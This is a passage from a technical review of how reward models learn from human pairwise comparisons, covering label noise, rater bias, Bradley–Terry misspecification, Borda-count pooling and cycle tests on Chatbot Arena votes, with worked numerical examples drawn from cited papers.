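On synthetic data, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values with 8,192 or more comparisons, and with 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10%. On answers from a language model, N = 2 eventually matched larger values but didn't beat them. There, 8,192 comparisons with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 with N = 16 and needed half as many generated answers.

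These results assume that the rater who picks the best output never makes a mistake. The analysis also understates the rater's work. Pukdee and colleagues say that finding the best of N outputs takes log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which has N − 1 matches. A rater who works through 2,048 sets of 16 in pairs makes 30,720 comparisons, almost four times the 8,192 needed when N = 2. A large N saves labor only if people can spot the best of 16 at a glance, which is more plausible for images than for long answers.

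### Large reward ranges

Many error bounds, including the constants in Shah and colleagues' upper bound, grow exponentially with the range of rewards because the logistic curve flattens at large reward gaps. Dividing a small error in a choice probability by the slope of the curve gives the corresponding error in the reward gap. With β = 1, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the probability becomes an error of 0.004 points of reward at a gap of 0, where the slope is 0.25, but about 3 points at a gap of 8, where the slope is only 0.0003.

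Such a pair is still easy to rank. Two good outputs are hard to rank when a developer compares each of them only with a poor one. Against an output worth 0, an output worth 8 wins 99.97% of the time and an output worth 9 wins 99.99% of the time. Telling those win rates apart takes tens of thousands of labels, whereas comparing the two good outputs directly takes 11.

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this observation to remove the exponential dependence on the reward range R in online training, where the developer collects new labels on the policy's own outputs as it improves. They report that every earlier guarantee for this setting required a number of labels that grew exponentially with R, and that other researchers had suspected this was unavoidable.

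Their algorithm compares new outputs with those of a fixed policy for a while, then replaces that policy with the improved one and repeats. This keeps the comparisons informative as the learner improves. The algorithm also explores outputs that might win more comparisons, whereas earlier algorithms explored outputs that might have a high reward.

The proof relies on a link between two shortfalls relative to the best output: an output's shortfall in reward and its shortfall in the chance of beating its opponent. If the output is at most 1 point better than its opponent, the first shortfall, in points of reward, is at most 20R times the second. This factor is proportional to R, so the number of labels grows only polynomially with R. In tests on language models, the algorithm also outperformed the alternatives that Chen and colleagues tried.

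A developer with a fixed dataset can't choose new opponents. Chen and colleagues explain that guarantees for that setting, such as those of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), require the dataset to cover the relevant prompts and outputs well enough.

### What random flips cost

Random flips make every estimate less accurate by a factor developers can calculate. Let p be the probability that a rater intends to choose the first output, and ε the known flip rate.

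1. The recorded label favors the first output with probability P = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.
2. The developer estimates P from n labels. On a close pair, the standard error is about 1/(2√n), with or without flips.
3. Solving for the intended probability gives p = (P − ε)/(1 − 2ε).
4. The division also magnifies the error in P, so the standard error of p is 1/[2(1 − 2ε)√n].

Flips therefore multiply the error by 1/(1 − 2ε). To compensate, the developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

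| Flip rate ε | Error multiplied by | Labels multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 100 |

On easy pairs the cost is higher: with β = 1 and a gap of 4, a flip rate of 0.1 triples the error.

More labels solve this problem only if the developer knows the flip rate ε. Suppose the true rate is 0.2 but the developer assumes 0.1. Flips reduce the edge in the labels to 60% of the rater's edge h, and the developer corrects for this by dividing by 0.8 instead of 0.6. Even with unlimited labels, the estimated edge is only 75% of h. The developer still ranks the two outputs correctly but underestimates the gap between them.

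### Injected noise in language model training

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong labels affect a trained system. They treated a reward model with 11 billion parameters as the truth and used it to label pairs of summaries and chatbot replies. They corrupted a chosen share of the labels, trained a smaller language model on the resulting data with DPO, and measured how often its outputs beat those of the starting model according to the same reward model.

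When the noise rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time when 45% of the labels were wrong, but it won less than half the time when the labels were completely random, so training on random labels made the model worse.

The 1/(1 − 2ε) factor has a similar shape, rising by a third between flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 but tripling between 0.35 and 0.45. The success at 45% noise is less surprising when there are many labels. Each label keeps at most 1% of its information at that rate, but 100,000 of them can still be worth up to 1,000 clean ones.

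The experiment measures win rate, whose relation to standard error is unknown, so it doesn't test the exact formula. If the theory is right, the steep part of the curve should begin at a higher noise rate when the dataset is larger.

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise: random flips, a rater with low precision, and random errors in the scores of the outputs. At the same noise rate, all three did similar harm. Under each kind, raters still tend to prefer the better output, so the experiment provides no evidence about raters who share a false belief. This limitation matters because they cite a finding that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences on one benchmark were wrong, and that figure doesn't distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones.

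### Deviations that do not average out

Systematic errors can leave a permanent loss. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider a developer who trains a policy over K rounds. In each round, J raters compare the policy's behavior with that of a fixed reference policy. Each rater's probability of preferring the policy's behavior may deviate from an ideal rater's. Let ω be the maximum total of any one rater's deviations over all K rounds.

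Shi and colleagues measure regret by win rate. In each round, the regret is how far the policy's chance of winning, as judged by the ideal rater, falls below that of the best policy. They prove that, for any algorithm, there are cases in which the total regret over K rounds is at least of the order of

the larger of √(K/J) and ω.

The first term is statistical error, which shrinks relative to K as labels accumulate and also shrinks with more raters. Collecting more labels or hiring more raters doesn't reduce the second term. With 10,000 rounds and four raters, √(K/J) is 50. If the raters deviate by an average of 5 percentage points, ω is 500. Hiring 100 raters instead of four cuts the first term to 10 but leaves the second at 500, or 0.05 per round. Up to a constant factor, the average regret can't fall below the average deviation.

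The two terms are equal when the average deviation is 1/√(KJ), where KJ is the total number of labels. With 40,000 labels, this is only half a percentage point. At larger deviations, systematic error can matter more than chance, again up to a constant factor.

Ignoring the deviations can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues' algorithm, which gives uncertain rounds less weight, keeps regret to about √(K/J) + ω. They construct a case in which a standard algorithm that treats every label as unbiased has regret of order ω√K, up to K. With four raters, 10,000 rounds and ω = 10, ω√K is 1,000, while √(K/J) + ω is 60. The standard algorithm allows only for random noise, so its estimated uncertainty shrinks too early and it keeps exploiting a mistaken estimate.

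The lower bound describes the most harmful deviations of a given size, and many deviations do less harm. Suppose the ideal rater has β = 1 and the real raters have β = 0.5. At a gap of 1, the real raters choose the better output 62% of the time instead of 73%. Over 10,000 such rounds, ω is about 1,090, yet the better output in every pair is still the more likely choice. A developer needs to know the direction of the deviations as well as their size.

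### One signal per target, or many

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) derives another limit that doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Cao models feedback as a two-stage channel. A person first forms an internal judgment, H, from what they want, U, and then expresses that judgment as feedback, Y. Limited attention and knowledge restrict the first stage. The labeling task restricts the second, since a click on one of two outputs can't convey everything the person thinks.

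Each stage can pass on only a limited amount of information, and the smaller limit, C, applies to the whole channel. This follows from the data-processing inequality. Suppose the learner has to identify which of M equally likely targets a person has in mind, and any wrong answer counts as an error. Identifying the target takes log M units of information, and the feedback supplies at most C. Fano's inequality then gives

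error probability ≥ 1 − (C + log 2)/log M.

For other measures of loss, Cao multiplies this floor by the smallest loss that a wrong choice can cause.

With 1,024 targets and a one-bit label, log M is 10 bits and C is 1 bit, so the floor on the error probability is 1 − 2/10, or 80%. The floor is loose. A single bit can at best split the targets into two groups, so the best guess is right with probability 2/1,024, and the true error probability is 99.8%.

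Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't push the error below this floor. Xing's Theorem 1 seems to contradict this. It also uses Fano's inequality, but the information from all n labels appears in the numerator:

error probability ≥ 1 − (d₁ + … + d_n + log 2)/log M,

where d_t is the most evidence that label t can provide for one target over another. The same proof works with the mutual information of each label in place of d_t, and a one-bit label can't exceed 1 bit of that. With 1,024 targets, the bound becomes 1 − (n + 1)/10.

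| Labels collected | Cao's floor | Xing's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 80% | 0% |

Both results are correct, because they describe different tasks. In Cao's definition, the learner sees one feedback signal and must act on the target behind it. The training data consist of other signals, each about a different, independent target. A larger dataset can teach the learner how to interpret a signal, but the learner still gets only one signal about each new target. In Xing's theorem, every label concerns the same target, so ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions, answered without error, are enough to identify it among 1,024 possibilities.

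Cao's floor fits a chatbot that gets one thumbs up or down from each user and tries to infer what that user wants. The usual RLHF project trains one shared reward model on thousands of labels, a setting that fits Xing's theorem. Cao's theorem doesn't show that more labels are useless for such a project.

Noisier raters may need to provide many more labels. With 1,024 targets, Xing's bound falls to 10% once the labels provide 8 bits in total. If every comparison has a gap of 2, raters with β = 1 provide at most 0.47 bits per label, so the developer needs at least 17 labels. With β = 0.1, the minimum rises to about 1,100 labels.

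A floor like Cao's can still exist for a shared target if all the labels depend on the same flawed judgment. Suppose every rater has read the same misleading article and can therefore only sort the 1,024 targets into the same four groups. Adding labels repeats only the second stage of the channel, so it can't recover information lost in the first. The labels together contain at most 2 bits about the target, and the error probability stays above 70% no matter how many there are.

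### The same labels in two different worlds

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, presents a bound for biased feedback on a small share of prompts. There are two possible worlds, and the developer doesn't know which is real. They differ only in which output is better on a share ρ of hard prompts, where raters have an edge of size h in one direction or the other. On all other prompts, labels are coin flips and provide no information. Let γ be the value lost by training the policy for the wrong world. Gaikwad proves that even the best method has a worst-case regret of at least

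(γ/4) exp(−nρκ), where κ = 4h atanh(2h).

Here κ is the evidence in one label on a hard prompt, and atanh is the inverse of tanh. On average, at most nρ of n labels fall on hard prompts, so the expected total evidence is at most nρκ.

This bound falls so quickly that a developer with an ordinary budget could ignore it, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*. If 5% of prompts are hard and h = 0.1, then κ is 0.081 and the bound halves every 171 labels. It starts at 25% of γ and falls to 3.3% after 500 labels, 0.4% after 1,000, and less than 0.01% after 2,000.

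The result depends on how one reads the definition of a label. In Gaikwad's wording, raters favor the truly better output with probability ½ + h in the first world and ½ − h in the second, but the better output differs between the two worlds. Suppose Jacob Zuma is still president in the first world and Cyril Ramaphosa is president in the second. If h = 0.1, raters are right 60% of the time in the first world and 40% of the time in the second, so 60% choose the Zuma answer in both.

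On this reading, the labels are the same in both worlds, so they contain no evidence about which one is real. The exponential bound is still true but far too optimistic. If a wrong choice loses γ in either world, no method can guarantee a regret below γ/2, even with unlimited labels.

The proof of the upper bound in Gaikwad's second theorem requires a different definition. The developer can tell which prompts are hard and infers which world is real from the majority of labels on them. This works only if the probability of choosing a particular output, such as the Zuma answer, is ½ + h in one world and ½ − h in the other. But then raters choose the better output 60% of the time in both worlds. Their feedback on hard prompts is weak but not misleading, so more labels solve the problem.

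With this definition, the upper bound is useful for planning. To reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ, the developer needs about 230 labels on hard prompts. Getting that many takes about 4,600 randomly drawn prompts, but a developer with a tool that identifies hard prompts can skip labeling the rest. With the literal definition, the same tool would not help, because the developer would also have to know which way the raters are wrong.

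### Finding the limit that applies

The table collects the formulas. "Of order" means up to a constant factor, and in some rows up to logarithmic factors.

| Parameter | Effect on the loss | Main assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision β, gap δ | Ordering two outputs takes at least 2(1 − 2α)²/[βδ tanh(βδ/2)] labels | β known, no default | Xing |
| Outputs d, labels n | Average squared error on compared pairs is of order d/(β²n) | Limited reward range, pairs chosen in advance | Shah and colleagues |
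| Comparison graph, λ₂ | Total squared error is at most of order d/(β²nλ₂) | As above | Shah and colleagues |
| Candidates N | Estimation error is proportional to 1/(N²λ), and λ can shrink with N | The selection of the best output is free of error | Pukdee and colleagues |
| Reward range R | Labels needed grow polynomially with R, not exponentially | The developer can update the opponent during training | Chen and colleagues |
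| Flip rate ε | Error grows by 1/(1 − 2ε), labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)² | ε known, close pairs | Derived above |
| Total deviation ω | Regret is at least of order ω, however many raters there are | The most harmful deviations of that size | Shi and colleagues |
| Capacity C, targets M | Error probability is at least 1 − (C + log 2)/log M | One feedback signal for each new target | Cao |
| Evidence d_t, targets M | Error probability is at least 1 − (d₁ + … + d_n + log 2)/log M | All labels concern the same target | Xing |
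| Hard share ρ, edge h | Regret is at least (γ/4) exp(−nρκ) | Raters are right more often than wrong | Gaikwad |

Before deciding whether to buy more labels, a developer can check for systematic deviation by having informed raters relabel one type of comparison. With 1,000 labels each from the original and informed raters, the smallest shift that can be clearly distinguished from chance is about 4.5 percentage points. In a project with 40,000 labels, systematic error can begin to outweigh statistical error at a deviation one-ninth that size, or about 0.5 points. If the informed raters favor the output that the original raters did not, the developer should spend the remaining budget on informing raters.

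## What a standard reward model learns when the rater model is wrong

Many developers fit the ordinary Bradley–Terry model regardless of what they believe about their raters. If every pair has the same precision β, they lose only the scale of the reward. If precision differs between pairs, the fitted scores can rank a worse output above a better one. This can happen even with unlimited labels, and even when most raters pick the better output in every pair.

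### The loop test

Suppose a developer has three answers to the question about South Africa's president. Answer A is a long paragraph with the right name, some context and a source. Answer B is one sentence with the right name, and answer C is one sentence that names a former president. Their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Raters compare the two short answers carefully but skim whenever one of the answers is long.

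Write ℓ_AB for the log odds of choosing A over B. The Bradley–Terry model requires ℓ_AB = r_A − r_B, and likewise for the other pairs. Going around the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives

ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC + ℓ_CA = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

Xing proves that the converse also holds. If comparisons link all the outputs and the log odds sum to zero around every loop, some set of scores reproduces them exactly:

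1. Choose one output as the reference and give it a score of 0.
2. Score any other output by adding up the log odds along a chain of comparisons from that output to the reference.
3. Two chains from the same output form a loop. The loop sums to zero, so both chains give the same score.
4. The difference between any two compared outputs' scores then equals the log odds for that pair.

With one precision for all pairs and no default, each log odds value is β times the reward gap. The gaps sum to zero around any loop, so the log odds do too, and the fit returns the true rewards multiplied by β. With unequal precision, the gaps get different weights and the sum is generally not zero. Xing gives an example that fits the three answers, where e is a small positive number:

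| Pair | Reward gap | Precision | Log odds | Choose the better answer at e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | e | e | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | e/2 | e | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 5e | 5e | 88% |

The majority is right in every comparison, but the log odds around the loop sum to e + 5e − e = 5e instead of zero, so no set of scores can reproduce them.

Labels that pass the test can still give the wrong ranking. Suppose β is 1 for every pair, but raters like B's confident tone, which adds 3 to the log odds of choosing B in each of its comparisons. This has the same effect as adding 3 to B's reward, so the log odds around the loop still sum to zero. The fitted scores are 2 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C, which wrongly puts B first.

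Labels can also fail the test when precision is the same everywhere, because flips shrink large log odds by a greater proportion than small ones. With β = 1 and a flip rate of 0.1, gaps of 1, 1 and 2 produce log odds of 0.78, 0.78 and 1.42, so the loop sums to 0.14 instead of 0.

### How correct majorities produce a wrong ranking

A developer can fit scores even if the labels fail the test. Fix C's score at 0 and write x and y for the scores of A and B. If each pair gets the same number of labels, maximum likelihood makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number:

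for A: σ(x − y) + σ(x) = σ(e) + σ(e)
for B: σ(y − x) + σ(y) = σ(−e) + σ(5e).

For small t, σ(t) is about ½ + t/4, so these equations become

2x − y = 2e
2y − x = 4e.

The solution is x = 8e/3 and y = 10e/3. The reward model ranks B first, so a system that returns the highest-scoring answer gives the user an answer worth 1 instead of 2. At e = 0.4, B also ranks first without the approximation, with an exact score of 1.11 compared with 0.98 for A.

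The fit must remove the loop sum of 5e, so it subtracts 5e/3 from each of the three steps around the loop. The log odds of A over B drop from e to −2e/3, which ranks B above A. This happens because raters notice that B is better than C far more reliably than they notice that A is better than either, so B's one clear win raises its fitted reward more than A's two narrow wins raise A's.

### The ranking depends on which pairs the developer samples

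Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general version. A Bradley–Terry fit minimizes the average KL divergence between the actual choice probabilities and the predicted ones, and each pair counts in proportion to how often raters compare it. Near an even split, the KL divergence is about one eighth of the squared difference in log odds. The fit therefore approximately minimizes

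Σ ρ_ij [ℓ_ij − (r_i − r_j)]²,

where ρ_ij is the share of labels on the pair i and j. This is a weighted projection: among all the log odds that scores can produce, the fit finds the closest to the observed ones.

In a single loop, each pair's part of the loop sum is inversely proportional to its share of the labels. The next table shows the result for the three answers when e is small.

| Share of labels on A–B, A–C, B–C | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
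|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 2.25e | 3.75e | B |
| One third each | 2.67e | 3.33e | B |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 3e | 3e | Tie |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 3.14e | 2.86e | A |
| None, 50%, 50% | e | 5e | B |
| 50%, none, 50% | 6e | 5e | A |

The raters behave identically in every row. In the last two rows, the comparisons form no loop, so the scores fit the labels perfectly and the loop test can't reveal a problem, even though one of the two rankings is wrong.

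A developer could give every pair equal weight, however many labels it has. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines its scores this way, as an unweighted projection of the log odds. The ranking then no longer depends on how often raters compare each pair, but in Xing's example equal weights put B first. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) likewise notes that balanced comparisons make a misspecified fit easier to interpret without removing the misspecification. It proposes a model with an extra term for cycles, which can describe the choices better, but the developer still can't tell how much of the log odds comes from reward and how much from attention.

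More labels don't fully correct for a wrong rater model. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on two sets of simulated choices, one that followed the Bradley–Terry model and one that violated it, designed to have the same best-fitting scores. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the best-fitting ones in both cases. The average error in predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they violated it.

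They also describe a way of collecting data that satisfies the model. If the preferred and rejected outputs for a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, the right score for an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. If someone wrote each preferred output by editing the rejected one, the draws are not independent, so the dataset deserves extra suspicion.

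### Pooled raters and the Borda count

When all pairs are equally common, the fit ranks outputs by their average win rate. At e = 0.4, answer B wins 64% of its comparisons, A wins 60% and C wins 26%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a standard reward model aggregates labels by Borda count whenever something that affects the raters' choices is missing from the model's input. Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. They call the missing information hidden context, and it could be the rater's identity, their income, or the instructions they received.

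Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B to C, and the other 40% prefer B to C to A. No rater makes mistakes.

| Output | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

A has the highest average value and wins a majority against each rival, but the reward model ranks B first. If members of the larger group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

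A standard reward model can also neglect a minority with a lot at stake. In their example, a college admissions chatbot asks students whether they want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most of the students are well off and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. The information is a slight nuisance to the majority and extremely valuable to the rest, but the labels don't record how much each student's preferred answer mattered to them.

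Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under a mild condition on the shape of the noise, pooling over hidden differences still ranks outputs by their average values if each output's deviation from its average is independent and has the same distribution. Attention that depends on the length of an answer doesn't meet this requirement.

The researchers studied a real case of pooling in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but a model trained on all of them doesn't receive the criterion used for each one. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

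| Labels used for training | Scores the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

One proposal is to learn a distribution of scores for each output, so that a wide spread can reveal disagreement between criteria. In one version, ranking answers by the low end of the distribution, instead of the average, cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%.

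### When average win rates give the right order

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives a condition under which equal sampling is enough: the better of two outputs must beat every third output at least as often as the worse one does. Raters meet this condition if their accuracy depends only on the reward gap and rises with it, even if they flip 10% of their labels. Xing's example violates it because A beats C only 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time.

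Tang and colleagues warn that unequal sampling can produce a wrong order even when the condition holds. A constant flip rate is enough to cause this. Suppose four outputs are worth 5, 4, 3 and 0, and raters have β = 1 and a flip rate of 0.1. The developer compares only three pairs: the best output with the worst, the second-best with the third, and the third with the worst.

- The best output beats the worst with log odds of 2.14, so its score is 2.14.
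- The second-best beats the third with log odds of 0.78, and the third beats the worst with log odds of 1.83, so the second-best scores 2.61.

The reward model ranks the second-best output first because flips cap the log odds of any single comparison at 2.2, while the log odds over a chain of smaller steps can add up to more. Splitting a large gap into steps makes the labels more informative, as the Fisher information calculation showed, but it puts outputs measured in steps on a different scale from those measured in one jump.

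### Testing for cycles in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Xing used its votes to look for cycles in real data. The items ranked are whole language models instead of single answers.

The original data contain 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing removed ties, which made up 31% of the votes, kept pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, and used the largest group of models connected by those pairs. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Linking 32 models without loops takes 31 pairs, so the other 43 pairs each add an independent loop.

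Xing measured the cyclic share, the part of the weighted squared log odds that the best-fitting scores can't reproduce. It is 31% for the three answers about South Africa, and it was 4.2% for Chatbot Arena. Random noise alone produces cycles, so Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and simulated 2,000 datasets from it, each with the original number of votes per pair. The simulated datasets had an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and 95% of them were below 3.5%. The p-value for Chatbot Arena's share was 0.008.

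The misfit is small. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed win rates, and Xing estimates that about 0.0013 bits remain after allowing for noise. Near an even split, that corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points in the predicted win rate. An error of that size matters little for models far apart in the ranking, but it could change the order of two neighbors.

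The result is also somewhat fragile. It held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100 (p = 0.046 and 0.008). It weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, and it was no longer significant when Xing included sparsely compared pairs. Xing suggests that ties weaken the signal by pulling every log odds value towards zero.

The votes also do not show that limited attention caused the cycles. They combine many users and prompts, and pooling can create cycles by itself. If a third of users prefer A to B to C, a third prefer B to C to A, and a third prefer C to A to B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Pooling prompts can have a similar effect, since one model may be best at coding and another at poetry. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where answers are hard to check, but that comparison had too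 little data to be conclusive (p = 0.088). There was no excess for mathematics, where careful checking should also matter.

Tang and colleagues reached the same conclusion on a larger set of about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models. They split the data in half, derived extra features from one half, and tested whether these features improved a Bradley–Terry model's fit to the other half. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, any improvement would be due to chance. They rejected the model (p = 0.001), and did the same for seven other datasets, including chess and tennis.

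Simple scores predicted Chatbot Arena votes about as well as more flexible methods did. Average log loss was 0.661 for Elo ratings and 0.662 for separate win rates for every pair of models, where lower is better and random guessing gets 0.693. In simulations, the flexible methods did better only once each player had played many games. Most RLHF datasets contain very few labels per output, so a developer may be better off with slightly wrong scores than with a model that has too many parameters to estimate.

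### Assuming too much or too little precision

A single wrong β is harmless when the scores can be rescaled to compensate, but it can do serious damage when the reward's scale is fixed, for example because the learner chooses from a list of candidate reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues found that, in this case, overestimating β is worse than underestimating it.

Suppose a learner has to decide whether a reward gap is 8 or 0, and the true gap is 8. The table shows the average evidence per label, in nats, for a gap of 8 over a gap of 0.

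| Rater's real precision | Learner assumes β = 1 | Learner assumes β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| β = 0.25 | −0.26 | 0.33 |

Underestimating the rater's precision β slows learning slightly. Overestimating it leads the learner to conclude that the outputs are equally good, and more labels reinforce that conclusion. A rater with β = 0.25 picks the worse output 12% of the time at this gap. A learner that assumes β = 1 predicts such a mistake once in 3,000 labels, so a single mistake outweighs ten correct labels, compared with two under the right β.

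Ghosal and colleagues' proofs use the same logic. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices whatever β the learner assumes. If the person makes a mistake that lowers the reward by δ, the learner assigns that choice a probability of at most e^(−βδ) under the true reward, and this bound shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows.

In the simulations, the learner first estimated β from 20 responses given under known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more. When the simulated people were very noisy, regret was much lower than when the learner assumed β = 1, and almost as low as when it knew the true β. In the study with seven real people, fitting β helped with the noisy demonstrations but made little difference for the near-optimal comparisons. A study of seven people using a colored grid is weak evidence about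 labeling long answers, where raters may make many more mistakes.

The advice to guess low has an exception for a learner that selects its own questions, because the selection depends on β. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1). Assuming β = 1 for both led to poor questions, and using the correct values to select questions considerably improved the result.

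### Can a tiny error in the rater model ruin the reward?

No rater model is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a pessimistic and an optimistic result on this question, both for demonstrations rather than comparisons.

The pessimistic theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but for whom the inferred reward has a squared error greater than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

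Suppose the data contain one action, a steering angle of 10 degrees. The proof constructs a person who, under one particular reward, is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to steer within a tiny range around 10 degrees, and who otherwise behaves as predicted. The range is so narrow that the overall divergence from the model is negligible. But the observed action falls inside it, so it is overwhelming evidence for that reward, and a learner with the standard model doesn't recognize this. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since the construction places the unusual behavior exactly where the data are.

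The optimistic theorem requires the logarithm of the choice probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. The average squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the person and the model.

The argument is short for a single pair of outputs, a true gap Δ and unlimited labels:

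1. Raters pick the better output with probability p, while the model predicts σ(Δ). The fit chooses the gap d for which σ(d) = p.
2. The average log likelihood is higher at d than at Δ, and the difference is exactly the KL divergence between p and σ(Δ).
3. Because the log likelihood peaks at d and curves at a rate of at least c, that difference is at least (c/2)(d − Δ)².
4. So (d − Δ)² is at most 2/c times the KL divergence.

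For the logistic curve, c shrinks as the range of gaps grows. With β = 1 and gaps of at most 2, c is 0.105, and a model error of 0.001 nats can shift the estimated gap by at most 0.14. With gaps of up to 8, c is 0.0003, and the same error can shift the estimated gap by at most 2.4.

When the reward gap between two options is large, even simple rater errors can badly distort the gap estimated from comparisons. Suppose the true gap is 12 and raters flip one label in a thousand, but the developer assumes they never do. The KL divergence between the real rater and the developer's model is only 0.004 nats, yet the estimated gap is 6.9 instead of 12.

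Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward, using simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the environment worked or were still learning the task. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, and trained a network to imitate them. As they gradually changed the learner's model of the player from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. In each test the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, whereas a reward model for language can be wrong in far more ways.

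### Ignoring a bias or modeling it roughly

Treating a biased person as merely noisy can be a large error in the rater model, which is why it can be worse than learning nothing from them. Chan and colleagues give the example of a short-sighted person who walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to notice a larger, more distant one. A learner that assumes the person is noisy but far-sighted infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

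A person's bias can help the learner if the learner knows exactly what the bias is, as with the driver who planned only three steps ahead. In simulated environments with 64 possible rewards, the researchers tested eight departures from rational behavior, including short-sightedness, optimism and random noise. With enough data, seven of the eight had at least one setting at which the learner inferred the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person.

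Nobody knows a real rater's biases exactly, but a rough model was often enough. Learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than those that assumed only noise. In one test, the simulated person looked a fixed number of steps ahead, while the learner assumed they gradually discounted the future. The learner used the wrong formula for short-sightedness but still inferred the reward more accurately than one that left short-sightedness out.

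## Separating the reward from the rater's attention

A learner that knows roughly how a rater goes wrong can often correct for it, but it can't learn this from labels alone. If precision and default can differ from pair to pair, any ranking of the outputs fits any set of labels perfectly. The developer needs to either assume a limit on this variation or measure something besides the label. Researchers have studied response time the most because labeling software can record it easily. It can reveal that raters stop too early, but generally not that they looked for a difference and failed to see it.

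### Any reward can fit the labels

Write ℓ for the log odds of a choice. In the attention-scaled model, ℓ = η + βΔ. Xing proves in one line that labels do not determine the rewards. Take any candidate rewards and any precisions, and give each pair the default

η = ℓ − βΔ.

The model then reproduces every choice probability exactly.

Suppose 55% of raters choose the answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa over the one that names Jacob Zuma, so ℓ = 0.2. The table lists five explanations, where Δ is the gap in favor of the Ramaphosa answer.

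| Explanation | Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are almost equally good | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| The Ramaphosa answer is much better, but few raters check | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| It is much better, but raters like the other answer's style | 2 | 1 | −1.8 |
| It is much worse, but raters like its style | −2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| The answers are equally good, and style decides | 0 | any | 0.2 |

A million labels would measure the 0.2 very precisely but wouldn't show which row is right. Xing points out that a larger reward model or a Bayesian prior doesn't help. With a prior, the developer gets a single estimate, but the choice between the rows comes from the prior. Two developers with different priors could use the same million labels and still disagree about which answer is better.

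Comparing more outputs doesn't separate the reward from the rater's attention. Three outputs, compared in pairs, give three log odds, but the model has eight unknowns: two reward gaps, three precisions and three defaults.

### One label measures one combination

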